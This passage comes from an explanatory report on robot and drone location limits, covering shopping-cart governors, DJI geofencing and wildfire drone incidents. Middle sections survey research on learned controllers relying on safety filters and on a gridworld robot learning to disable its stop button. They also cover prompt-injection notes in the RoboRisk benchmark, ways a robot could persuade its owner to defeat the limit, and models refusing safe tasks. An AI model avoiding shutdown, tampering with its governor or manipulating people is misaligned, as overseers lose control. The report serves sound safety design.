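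A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill these gaps. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies review. Novanta, a company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid that carried shopping home for its owner.

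### When a stopped robot is in the way

Wheeled robots don't fall over when they stop, but stopping can still cause trouble. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident when Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, approached on its way to a customer. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that officers told it to turn round, but it kept moving towards the area they had closed off. It then stopped and stayed there while the SWAT team set off a stun grenade at a house. Geo.tv (2026) reports that no operator was with the robot, so the police had to contact DoorDash. According to Libertatea's *Scenă ireală în SUA*, the robot left only after the operation, when an employee took manual control and guided it onto a truck.

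DoorDash said in a statement Moritz quotes that the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. But officers had to deal with it during an armed incident and had no way to make it leave.

Nobody has reported that a proximity limit stopped Dot, but a governor could produce the same result. Standing still with the brakes on seems safe for the robot, but whether it is safe for other people depends on where the robot has stopped. It could block a fire engine, a wheelchair ramp or a railway crossing.

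Weight makes the problem worse. Dot weighs 350 pounds (159 kg), according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025). If its wheels lock when it stops, sliding it over dry asphalt would take roughly 1,000 N of force, more than most people can manage alone. A robot this heavy needs a brake release that a police officer or passer-by can find and use. The release should work only while someone holds it, so that the robot can't roll away when they let go. California has gone further with driverless cars by letting emergency services order them to leave an area.

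A better fallback would stop the robot somewhere harmless. If the cart reaches its trigger distance halfway across a road, it could continue towards its owner at walking pace, which usually reduces the distance and gets it out of traffic. But the governor would have to locate the owner and check that the way is clear, which would make it harder to verify. For a light cart, a simple stop with an easy brake release may be better.

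### The cost of false alarms

A needless stop can obstruct people just as much as a necessary one, so the rate of false alarms matters. Suppose the cart's governor checks the distance ten times a second and the cart runs for eight hours a day. That makes

10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 checks a day.

If one check in 100,000 wrongly puts the cart beyond its trigger distance, the cart will stop needlessly about three times a day. A company with 10,000 carts would have nearly 29,000 needless stops a day, some of them in the middle of a road.

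The usual remedy is to act only after several bad readings in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive readings are all wrong is one in 100,000 cubed, or one in a million billion, so the cart would almost never stop by mistake. Waiting for the second and third readings adds 0.2 s, which at full speed shortens the trigger distance for a seated owner by 0.4 m.

If errors were independent, though, two readings would be enough. The cart would stop needlessly about once in 95 years, and the added delay would be only 0.1 s. A third reading is useful because errors, like missing heartbeats, tend to come in bursts. If one false alarm in ten lasts for three readings or more, the three-reading rule still leaves a needless stop every three or four days, which is a tenfold improvement but far more frequent than independent errors would cause.

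The cart can avoid the extra delay by braking on the first bad reading and cutting the power only on the third. If the second reading is good, the cart releases its brakes after slowing by about 0.15 m/s, which the owner will hardly notice. By the third bad reading the cart is already stopping, so waiting for confirmation does not lengthen the stopping distance.

This works because braking is easy to undo. Firing an explosive wire cutter cannot be undone, so a drone's governor needs stronger evidence before it does so. Safeguard reports some faults in its navigation data only if they persist for a set time. On practice flights over the 50 m square, at up to 5 m/s and 30 m high, it gave a few boundary warnings and no termination signals.

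Better readings also reduce false alarms without adding delay. Geuther and colleagues first mounted Safeguard's satellite antennas on a tray under the drone, and found that moving them to the top deck greatly reduced the position error. An accurate sensor allows a larger trigger distance, so the cart reaches it less often in ordinary use.

### Lost signals and missing owners

Sometimes the governor has no distance reading. Safeguard uses two sources of satellite position and ends the flight if either fails or if they disagree by too much. This rule prevents a drone from flying on with an unknown position, but the second source adds another way for a failure to bring down a healthy aircraft. The rule makes sense over an empty field, where losing the drone is better than letting it fly away.

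The cart should make a controlled stop when it loses the signal, whatever the cause. If the signal returns within a few seconds, the cart can continue. Otherwise, it should sound an alert and send its position to its owner's phone, in case the owner hasn't noticed that it stopped.

An owner who collapses is a harder case. The tag is still working and only 2 m away, so the governor detects nothing wrong, although nobody is supervising the cart. Railways have long dealt with the same problem by fitting alarms that sound when a driver hasn't touched the controls for a while and apply the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The cart's tag could contain a motion sensor and buzz after a minute of complete stillness. If the owner didn't press a button, the cart would stay put and call for help. But the tag would also buzz whenever its owner sat quietly on a bench.

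Suppose an ambulance then takes the owner away, or the owner gets on a bus. The cart can't usefully return to its reference point, the owner, because following the vehicle would take it into traffic. Going home alone would break the limit. It has to wait where it is, perhaps for hours, until someone fetches it. On a pavement 1.5 m wide, a cart 0.6 m wide leaves a gap of 0.9 m, about the least that a wheelchair user needs, so it helps if the cart pulls in to the side whenever its owner stops, before anything has gone wrong.

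### Who may restart the robot

Restarting a robot can be more dangerous than stopping it, because people move closer to one that has stopped. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. In another accident, someone accidentally switched the power on while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand.

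Something similar could happen with the cart. Its owner might walk out of a shop and back into range while a child is climbing on the stationary cart. If the cart sets off as soon as the owner is in range, the child may fall.

OSHA allows a robot to restart automatically after a category 2 stop only if the safety system can confirm that nobody is in the protected space. Covering that whole space with sensors is much harder on a pavement than in a factory. The cart should therefore restart automatically only after a brief loss of signal, and only if its sensors detect nobody touching it or in its way. After a longer stop, the owner should have to press a button on the cart, where they can see what is around it. Pressing the button also proves that the owner is within reach, which the tag cannot do.

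If the governor has cut the power because of a fault, restoring it should not start the wheels. The governor should repeat its self-test, then wait for someone to press the button. If the test fails, only a technician should be able to return the cart to service. Owners in a hurry will be tempted to bypass this, and OSHA lists pressure to resume work among the causes of robot accidents.

A passer-by or police officer should be able to move the robot but not restart its automatic driving. The brake release is enough for a small cart. For a robot too heavy to push, the designer could add a button that drives it slowly while the button is held down. Factory robots move at no more than 0.25 m/s while someone programs them at close range, and at that speed a robot could clear a traffic lane 3 m wide in 12 s. The governor would have to permit this movement even when the owner is out of range, because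 otherwise the limit would keep the robot in the road. Whether the manufacturer should be able to restart or disable the robot remotely is a separate question.

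## Does the limit hold when a learned system drives the robot?

The limit should hold as long as the governor is separate from the learned system, meaning that it takes its own distance readings and controls the motors' power. Such a governor doesn't depend on how the controller works. If the trigger distance allows for the fastest the cart can drive away, the limit holds even when a learned controller constantly drives toward the edge.

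*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) made this argument for systems that learn by trial and error. Its governor, called a shield, depends only on the commands it receives, a simplified model of the surroundings and the rule it enforces. The shielded systems performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. But somebody has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe. The model for a proximity limit needs little more than the cart's five figures and the owner's top speed, but nobody knows how to write one for a rule such as "don't break anything".

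Desai and colleagues had a drone fly figures of eight under a controller built from data. It followed the path closely on some laps but strayed dangerously on others, which shows why such protection is useful. Their guarantee covers a controller like this, provided that the drone's estimate of its own position is accurate within known bounds.

Assumptions like that one are more doubtful when the controller has learned its behavior. A fault in hand-written code is not especially likely to occur when the governor's sensors are wrong. But training strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher score, which could include getting past the governor.

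### What a controller learns from being corrected

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favors the actions that earn more. Suppose the cart's manufacturer trains a controller this way in simulation, with a reward for getting the shopping home quickly. If the governor is active during training, the cart never passes 7.6 m, so the controller never learns what happens beyond that distance. It may also lose little reward by driving hard toward the limit, because the governor brakes in time, so it can come to rely on the governor to stop the cart.

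Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this dependence by training 880 systems. They compared four kinds of governor and two learning algorithms, repeated each combination with ten random seeds, and tested the finished systems with the governor on and off. They concluded that training with a governor "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning methods and found that many comparisons were biased toward the new method. Once they corrected for this bias, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

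Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the dependence in *CBF-RL*. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal in a walled square without touching the walls or any obstacle, so the task included a keep-in limit. They trained some controllers with a safety filter that corrected unsafe commands, some with a penalty for proposing such commands, and some with both. The penalty grew with the size of the correction the filter would make. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

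| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The controller trained with only a filter did very well with the filter on, but when the researchers removed it, the controller did worse than one trained without any protection. Adding the penalty almost eliminated the problem. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without the filter. It steered round obstacles even when its commands pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high.

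The controller's dependence on the governor matters because the governor will occasionally fail. In the earlier example of 10,000 carts that each run for two hours a day, about seven governors a year could fail dangerously. If each governor tests itself at the start of the day, a cart whose governor fails drives for an hour on average before the next test detects the fault. If the controller commands the cart past the trigger distance once a month, about one fault in 60 leads to a breach, or one breach in eight years across the fleet. If it does so ten times a day, about nine faults in ten lead to a breach, or six or seven breaches a year, even though the governor is equally reliable.

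Some researchers accept the dependence and never remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. The proof requires a filter that never blocks a safe command. The cart's flat 2.9 m rule doesn't meet that requirement, because it also stops a cart that is catching up with its owner. The limit would still hold, but the cart might learn to move slowly, close behind its owner.

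*FAITH* (2026) follows the same approach and leaves safety out of the reward, so the controller adapts to the filter only by experiencing its corrections. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller also decided how long to wait between commands. Controllers trained without a governor needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many commands as those trained with one. Those trained with a governor could send fewer because they depended on it to make long gaps safe.

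*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test on a real robot. A four-legged robot played a touchdown game against a person on a small field, and it lost at once if it fell, caused a collision or crossed the boundary. The researchers first trained a filter, then trained the controller with the filter in place and kept the same filter for the matches. The robot avoided all three violations in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

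In simulation, adding the filter to controllers that had trained without it made them safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but they won only slightly more games. The controllers still produced unsafe moves, which the filter kept interrupting. A manufacturer that fits a governor to an already trained controller should therefore expect a safer cart that stops often.

A violation in one or two rounds out of ten would be unacceptable for a governor, though the opponent was trying to beat the robot and the figure includes falls. The filter was itself a neural network and ran on the robot's own computer alongside the controller. The black-box argument covers only the learned controller, so it gives no assurance about a governor that is also learned.

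For the cart, I would penalise corrections during training and keep the governor afterwards. The manufacturer should also test the controller with the governor disconnected, in simulation or a fenced yard. Once the cart is in service, the manufacturer should record how often the governor acts. If that rate jumps after a software update, the new controller may have started to rely on the governor.

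### Learning to avoid being stopped

A penalty for being corrected rewards the controller for avoiding corrections, but the controller may be able to do that without staying near the owner.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that moves through a warehouse drawn as a grid. The robot loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The only route to the goal passes through a cell where the robot has a 50% chance of being stopped, in which case it stays there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the stop.

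Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 14. The direct route earns 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. Pressing the button first earns 36 every time. A system that maximises its reward will therefore press the button, even though nobody gave it any goal about its own survival.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a robot exploring at random might lock a door, find that its trials last longer and earn more reward, and so learn to lock the door. If the door happens to keep out the person with the stop button, the robot has learned to avoid being stopped without knowing that the button exists.

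Researchers call a system safely interruptible if it neither seeks nor avoids interruption. A robot that expects to lose more points by carrying on has an incentive to get itself switched off. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's formal definition, under which a system is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns behavior that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

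Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the best action that could follow it, so overriding the next action doesn't lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it explores enough. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses what actually happened next. A forced stop therefore lowers its estimates for the actions that led to the stop, and the robot learns to avoid those situations.

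The proof covers only governors that replace one action with another, as a safety filter does. A governor that holds the cart still until its owner returns is more like the warehouse cell, where disabling the stop increases the robot's reward. Leike and colleagues also list the policy gradient method among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used descendants of it. Neither team's robot could disable its filter, so the experiments couldn't show whether it would have learned to.

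A controller that stops learning when it leaves the factory can't learn new behaviour from being stopped on the pavement. But if the manufacturer retrains it every month on recordings from customers' carts, those recordings will include every stop, and the next version can learn from them.

### Language models in control of a robot arm

A language model has usually finished training before it is put on a robot, so dependence on a particular governor is less of a concern. But it can read signs, follow instructions from strangers and make plans that its designers never considered. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how safely such models control a robot arm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical arm with props such as silicone knives.

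Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. In other tasks, the obvious route is dangerous, a hand or a pet appears partway through, or the model has to remember an allergy mentioned earlier. Others contain a written note meant to take over the robot, such as one stating that safety checks are disabled.

Zhu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with and without a safeguard called LEASH. The table shows the percentage of runs they judged harmful.

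| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Physical arm | Physical arm with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 77% | 38% |

"Harm" here includes potential harm, such as carrying a cup of milk over a power strip without spilling any. In some tasks, just trying to pick up the dangerous object counted. The figures therefore measure how often a model acted unsafely, and actual accidents would be rarer. Each model attempted each physical task only once. With no harm in 13 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%.

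LEASH gives the model a written safety policy of 13 rules and adds three checks, all performed by a second AI model. The second model reviews the task before planning starts, reviews each action, and separately reviews certain steps that may be impossible to undo. It uses the camera images to give each proposal a safety score, and the software blocks any proposal that scores too low. The controlling model needs new approval for each action before it can move the arm.

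The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the checks. The models tested without LEASH didn't receive the safety policy, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy on its own because of the cost. In simulation, the first check blocked only about half of the harmful tasks. The two stronger OpenAI models, Astra and Sol, had been given the policy and refused the rest themselves.

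Unlike the cart's physical cut-off, LEASH works best with models that already behave well. GPT-6 Luna proposed more unsafe actions when it was in control, and 25 to 33 of them passed the second check, depending on the reviewing model. On the physical arm, the first check judged only 67% to 73% of tasks correctly, compared with about 81% in most of the simulations. The last check covers only opening the gripper and pouring.

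LEASH would also be too slow to enforce a proximity limit. Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 s, and the cart can travel 3 to 4 m in that time. The delay hardly matters for an arm that spends four minutes on a task.

Still, LEASH can catch things that a distance sensor can't, such as a robot putting a phone into water. A language-model robot could reasonably have both something like LEASH to check its actions and a governor to limit where it acts.

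Such judgement can also make a robot too cautious. On the physical arm, no model safely completed either of the two tasks next to a person's hand. Most models refused or stopped short, and Grok 4.7 caused harm in both tasks when it ran without LEASH. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models that had refused started work at once. A cart this cautious would be safe but of little use on a busy pavement.

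### Keeping the controller out of the governor

Some AI agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down or gone beyond the scope they had permission to work in, so a cart's controller must have no write access to the governor, its settings or its sensors. A designer can follow this rule without knowing why agents do this or whether the controller ever would.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives similar advice for AI agents in general. It recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. An instruction in a language model's prompt doesn't meet this recommendation, and neither does a limit that the model can change through a software function it has merely been told not to use.

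Write access can take less obvious forms than a line of code that changes 7.6 to 76:

| Way in | What could go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The controller raises the limit through the owner's phone app | The governor accepts changes only through a connection the controller can't use |
| Software updates | The cart's main computer installs altered governor software | The governor checks the manufacturer's digital signature itself |
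| Distance readings | The main computer passes on the tag's signal and changes it | The tag's receiver connects directly to the governor |
| Power supply | The controller switches the governor off | The relay opens when the governor's heartbeat stops |
| Physical contact | A robot with an arm presses its own restart button or picks up the tag | The button is out of the arm's reach, and the cart stops if the tag is on board |

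A robot can disturb its own sensors through physical contact without any plan to do so. This is easy to overlook with a cart, which has no hands. Zhu and colleagues report that Grok 4.7 hit the camera on the robot's wrist in physical trials, and they attribute part of that model's harm to unstable motion.

Letting the controller read the governor's data is less dangerous than letting it write to the governor. A controller that receives the measured distance can slow down early and avoid a harsh stop, so it makes sense for the governor to send the figure over a one-way link, such as the optical isolators on NASA's Safeguard. A learning controller could also use the figure to detect when the sensor reads short, but this gives it no advantage if the designer has allowed for the sensor's worst error.

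A second cut-off that doesn't depend on the first also helps. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the aircraft has separate safety trips that switch off the neural network and its filter together, and a human pilot on board can take over at any time. If the cart's filter had a simple relay as a backup, the filter could be complicated, or even learned, without the limit depending on it.

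### What a distance limit cannot stop

Even a perfectly isolated governor enforces only a distance. Every harmful act in RoboRisk happened within reach of an arm at a table, so a 7.6 m limit would not have prevented any of them, including the time Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy. If a cart like the one in the example had an arm and a language model, it could do the same kinds of harm beside its owner, such as handing them the wrong pill, even if it moved slowly and gently.

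A proximity limit doesn't restrict what a cart can do over a network. With a mobile connection, the cart could order goods, send messages in its owner's name, unlock a front door or give instructions to another robot that has no proximity limit. Opening the motor relay stops none of this, because the computer and its radio still have power. Cutting their power too would prevent this, but then the cart couldn't report where it had stopped. A better arrangement is to add a second, very simple transmitter that can only send the cart's position to one phone. The governor can then disconnect the main computer from the network when it stops the wheels. That would protect the owner only after the cart had reached its limit, so the cart also needs separate restrictions on which services its controller can use the rest of the time.

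Finally, a robot that can talk can ask people for help. It might ask a passer-by to lift it onto a bus, and the governor has no control over a robot that someone is carrying. It might also suggest that its owner put the tag in the basket "so that you don't lose it", which would defeat the limit without the controller needing access to the governor.

A motion sensor in the tag could let the governor detect when the tag is riding in the basket. A tag in a pocket sways with each step, while one in the basket shakes in time with the wheels. The governor would stop the cart when the tag's movement matched the cart's. This wouldn't help if the cart persuaded its owner to give the tag to a stranger heading the same way as the cart.

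## How well have location limits worked in practice?

The longest record of a location limit in everyday use comes from drones made by DJI, a Chinese company with an estimated market share of 76% to 90%, according to DroneXL (2026). For about a decade, software on DJI's drones stopped them from entering certain areas, but now it only warns the pilot. These keep-out limits had fixed boundaries, and the software enforced them using the drone's own satellite receiver, without a separate governor. Because DJI turned the limits off, comparing the years before and after should show how much effect they had.

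### From airport zones to a live map

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones, around airports, in 2013. Early in 2015, one of its drones crash-landed on the White House lawn. Robohub's *Liability concerns for drone co's imposing technical measures* (2015) reports that DJI responded with a compulsory software update barring flights within 15.5 miles (25 km) of central Washington.

A wider system followed that November. It compared the drone's position with a map of restricted areas, including prisons and power stations (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*). The new map also included temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires. A drone inside a restricted zone would not take off, and one that reached the edge of a zone in flight slowed down and hovered (Popular Science, 2025, *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*).

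Some people have good reasons to fly in such places, such as an airline that wants to inspect its own aircraft with a drone. DJI therefore let users unlock some zones themselves after registering a phone number and a credit card. This identified the pilot but did not establish that they had permission to fly there.

### Flights the zones did not stop

*Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B*, a 2018 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, used a radio receiver to record 190 flights by DJI drones over 13 days at Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. One drone flew at 90 feet, within a quarter of a mile of a runway's approach path, seconds before or after an aircraft came in to land. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the geofence may have prevented two drones near the airport from flying. The researchers could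 not tell why it had let others fly.

The shape of the zone may partly explain this. At the time, DJI blocked flights within a circle that passed through both ends of the airport's longest runway. Aircraft are already low just before they reach the runway, when they are still outside the circle.

AVweb reports that the researchers judged geofencing zones "relatively ineffective" unless the zones restricted what the drone could do. Zones that only displayed a warning, or that pilots could easily override, did not seem to deter many flights. However, thirteen days at one airport is a small sample, and the receiver could detect only drones that were switched on, so the data would not include pilots who stayed home because of the geofence.

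### Why DJI replaced the limits with warnings

DJI removed the limits in stages. It announced the change for the United States (DJI, 2025) and later extended it worldwide (DJI, 2025).

| Date | Where warnings replaced the limits |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The remaining EU countries, and the United States from 13 January |
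| From 17 November 2025 | All remaining markets, with agricultural drones following from December |

A pilot who approaches one of these areas now sees an alert they can dismiss. DJI (2025) defended the American change in a post that gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not required geofencing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. regulator, could approve a flight near an airport instantly through an automated service, but the pilot then had to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone. That delay was particularly serious for emergency services. DJI's zones also followed an international standard for airports and did not always match the FAA's own map. Finally, most drones now broadcast Remote ID, a signal that identifies them like a number plate.

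The delays and mismatched maps were problems, but DJI could have addressed them by using the FAA's map and unlocking zones faster, while keeping the limit. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after an intrusion but does not stop the drone. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones weighing less than 250 g, which the old zones also covered.

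DJI maintains that the system was always for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that refuses to take off. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed with the change and wrote that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He was in a good position to know, though he was defending a policy from his time at the company. In its post, DJI reports "no evidence of increased risk" in the EU but gives no figures, and Schulman gives none in the remarks Engadget quotes.

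### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a plane that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, flew it at least 2,500 m towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing of the plane, a Super Scooper that collects water and drops it on fires. The two crew members landed safely.

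The plane was out of service for four days. Courthouse News Service's *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced the drone's pilot to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution.

DJI's limits were still in force in the United States, so their removal can't have caused the collision. It is less clear why the limits didn't prevent it. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing, which they alleged had failed, according to PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025).

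Moore (2025), in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, an article for AOPA, suggests that even a perfect geofence based on the temporary flight restrictions around the fires might not have covered the collision site, because the plane's flight path that day appears to have stayed clear of them. However, the U.S. Forest Service says the drone was violating a restriction. Moore dates the collision to 8 January, a day earlier than the prosecutors do. If he checked the restrictions for the wrong day, his argument fails, because Gizmodo (2025) reports that they had only just come into force on the 9th. In that case, the drone's map may have been out of date.

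A limit of 500 m from the pilot would have stopped the drone about 2 km short of the collision, whatever its map contained. American rules already require pilots to keep their drones in sight.

### What the counts of intrusions show

*Busy airspace*, a Forest Service article (Avitt, 2026), reports 218 sightings of drones over active American wildfires in 2025, including 184 at the Palisades Fire and the nearby Eaton Fire. The comparable national total for seven years, presumably the previous seven, was 125.

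Each sighting can halt aerial firefighting for up to 15 minutes. If each of the 184 sightings had caused a separate 15-minute halt, aircraft would have lost 46 hours.

The increase in sightings in 2025 may not be evidence against removing the limits. The change came while the Los Angeles fires were still burning, and Avitt does not say how many of the sightings came before it. The fires were also very large and close to a very large city with many drone owners. Soon after the collision, the authorities formed a task force with equipment that detects a drone as soon as someone switches it on. The task force made 49 detections and interceptions in one day, so part of the increase may come from better detection. The Forest Service suspects that the true number of intrusions is even higher.

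Excluding the two exceptional fires, there were 34 drone sightings in 2025, nearly twice the earlier average of about 18 a year. That number is small, and the increase could reflect more drones, more fires or more people looking out for drones.

Airport figures are also hard to interpret. The opinion article *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (Khan, 2026) cites 601 drone sightings near American airports from April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. Both quarters came more than a year after the change, and people probably fly more drones in spring than in winter.

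Sightings can also be mistaken. In June 2026 an airline pilot approaching New York reported a possible collision with a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no sign of one. Popular Science notes that American authorities received more than 5,000 reports of drones within a few weeks in late 2024, many of which may have been of planes, satellites or planets. Jalopnik's *A Different Kind Of 'Drone Strike'* suggests DJI's change may increasingly contribute to such encounters, but it offers no before-and-after comparison.

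In Germany, drone sightings at international airports rose from 101 in the first half of 2025 to 166 in the first half of 2026, according to Fakti's *Number of drone sightings at German airports has risen significantly* (2026). DJI had introduced its warnings there in January 2024, before both periods. Berlin's airport accounts for at least 20 of the 65 additional sightings, with 28 in the first half of 2026 compared with eight in all of 2025. Air traffic controllers think a new detection system explains Berlin's increase.

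### What a fair comparison would need

None of these counts separates the effect of DJI's change from the effects of growing traffic and better detection. Counting intrusions per flight would remove most of the effect of traffic.

Suppose a fixed set of sensors detects 1,000 DJI flights around an airport in the year before the change, 20 of them inside the formerly locked zone. In the year after, it detects 1,500 flights, 45 of them inside the zone. Of the 25 additional intrusions, 10 come from the extra traffic and 15 from the rise in the share of flights entering the zone, from 2% to 3%.

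If better sensors detect more drones everywhere, the number of intrusions per flight stays the same, because recorded intrusions and recorded flights rise together. But a new sensor beside the runway would raise that rate even if pilots behaved as before. So the researcher needs a comparison group, such as drones from makers that did not change their software, or areas where DJI had only ever given warnings. If intrusions per flight rose just as much in that group, removing the limits was probably not the cause.

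DJI removed its locked zones in Germany before it removed them in the United States, which provides another check on whether they worked. If the zones had been keeping drones out, intrusions per flight should have risen in Germany during 2024 and in the United States only from 2025. The American rise might be gradual, because pilots there had to accept an app update before the zones disappeared.

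Suitable data may already exist. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by a university group that does research for the FAA, used Remote ID sensors near American airports and found drones flying above the legal ceiling of 400 feet. DroneXL reports that a follow-up project uses the same network of 166 sensors at 64 locations. According to ASSURE's *2025 Annual Report*, the follow-up's first phase ran from November 2024 to December 2025, so it spans the American change.

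However, the sensors have limited range, the researchers had restricted access to the largest airports, and a light drone with Remote ID switched off doesn't appear in the data at all. In December 2025 the U.S. communications regulator also stopped authorising new foreign-made drone models. This complicates later American data because it will gradually change the mix of drones in the air.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how often the old zones blocked a take-off or stopped a drone in flight, and what the pilot did next. A pilot who gave up might have intruded without the limit, while one who unlocked the zone with permission was only delayed. DJI could settle much of its disagreement with Schulman by publishing such records, if it kept them.

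The Daytona Beach study found that warnings deterred few flights, and DJI has since turned all its locked zones into warnings. Intrusions by pilots who don't know the rules have therefore probably increased, but the study is too small to show by how much.

### Why location limits fail

**The boundary is missing or out of date.** A drone can stay within its mapped limits and still fly somewhere dangerous, as may have happened over Los Angeles. This can also happen when a permanent boundary is too small. General Aviation News (2023) describes a study around Dallas-Fort Worth that found 24 cases between 2018 and 2021 in which a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. Most were within 1.5 miles of a runway's approach or departure zone, so the researchers recommended extending the drone exclusion zones at the ends of high-risk runways from about 1 mile to 3.5 miles.

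The shopping cart largely avoids this problem because its boundary is a circle around its owner, which it can locate without a map. It would need a map if its maker also wanted to keep it off railway crossings.

A location limit can fail when the robot's measured position is wrong. DJI allowed for this error with a buffer about 20 m (66 feet) wide around each locked zone. For a zone with a radius of 3 km, the buffer adds only about 1% to the closed area. Limits on the ground are often much smaller, so the same error matters more.

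Many cities require shared electric scooters to slow down in certain squares and parks. The phones that Palathinkal and colleagues tested estimated their own error at a median of 8.4 m directly beside a building. If a scooter's receiver is no better, an operator would have to draw the slow zone 8.4 m inside the edge of the square to avoid slowing riders on the surrounding streets. In a square 40 m across, the slow zone would then cover only about a third of the area, and about one reading in three could still be off by more than the margin. A receiver this inaccurate could not enforce a no-riding rule on a pavement 3 m wide.

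A better receiver would help but may not be enough. The slow laboratory vehicles in the York experiment had far more accurate positioning and still overran in seven of nine configurations.

**The user overrides the limit.** DJI's self-authorised unlocking allowed this in some zones from 2015, and dismissible warnings now allow it everywhere. Some overrides are legitimate, since a fire service may need to fly over a fire. An override is a failure when the person who lifts the limit has no permission or doesn't understand its purpose.

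Removing a limit can also cause trouble for people who still rely on it. In September 2025 a man flew a drone near a federal building in Oregon, inside a temporary restricted area with a one-mile radius. Haub (2025), in *Sentencing Letter*, writes that his client believed the Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. The letter does not name the maker, and a defence lawyer has good reason to present a client as careless rather than defiant. Still, the case resembles that of the learned controllers that drove worse once researchers removed their filter.

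A limit can also hold and still contribute to an injury. In May 2021 a pilot in Georgia was demonstrating a DJI drone to a sheriff's office beside a prison. He didn't know there was a locked zone around the prison, and he had taken off inside the zone's buffer. When he switched on the drone's return mode, it stopped at the edge of the buffer, 17 m from its starting point, and hovered about 2 m up over a parked vehicle, where it couldn't land. It didn't respond to his manual commands because it was still in return mode. He left that mode four times but switched it back on within seconds each time. He then grabbed the landing gear and tried to pull out the batteries, and a propeller cut tendons and nerves in his hand.

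The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists his decision to hold the drone as the probable cause and poor planning as a contributing factor. The design also played a part, because the drone had accepted a home point that its geofence would not let it reach. A cart that returns to its owner could get stuck the same way if the owner stood in an area the cart must not enter. Its governor should check for such conflicts before the cart sets off and, if one arises on the way, stop the cart and tell the owner why.

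## Which laws tie robots to a person or a place?

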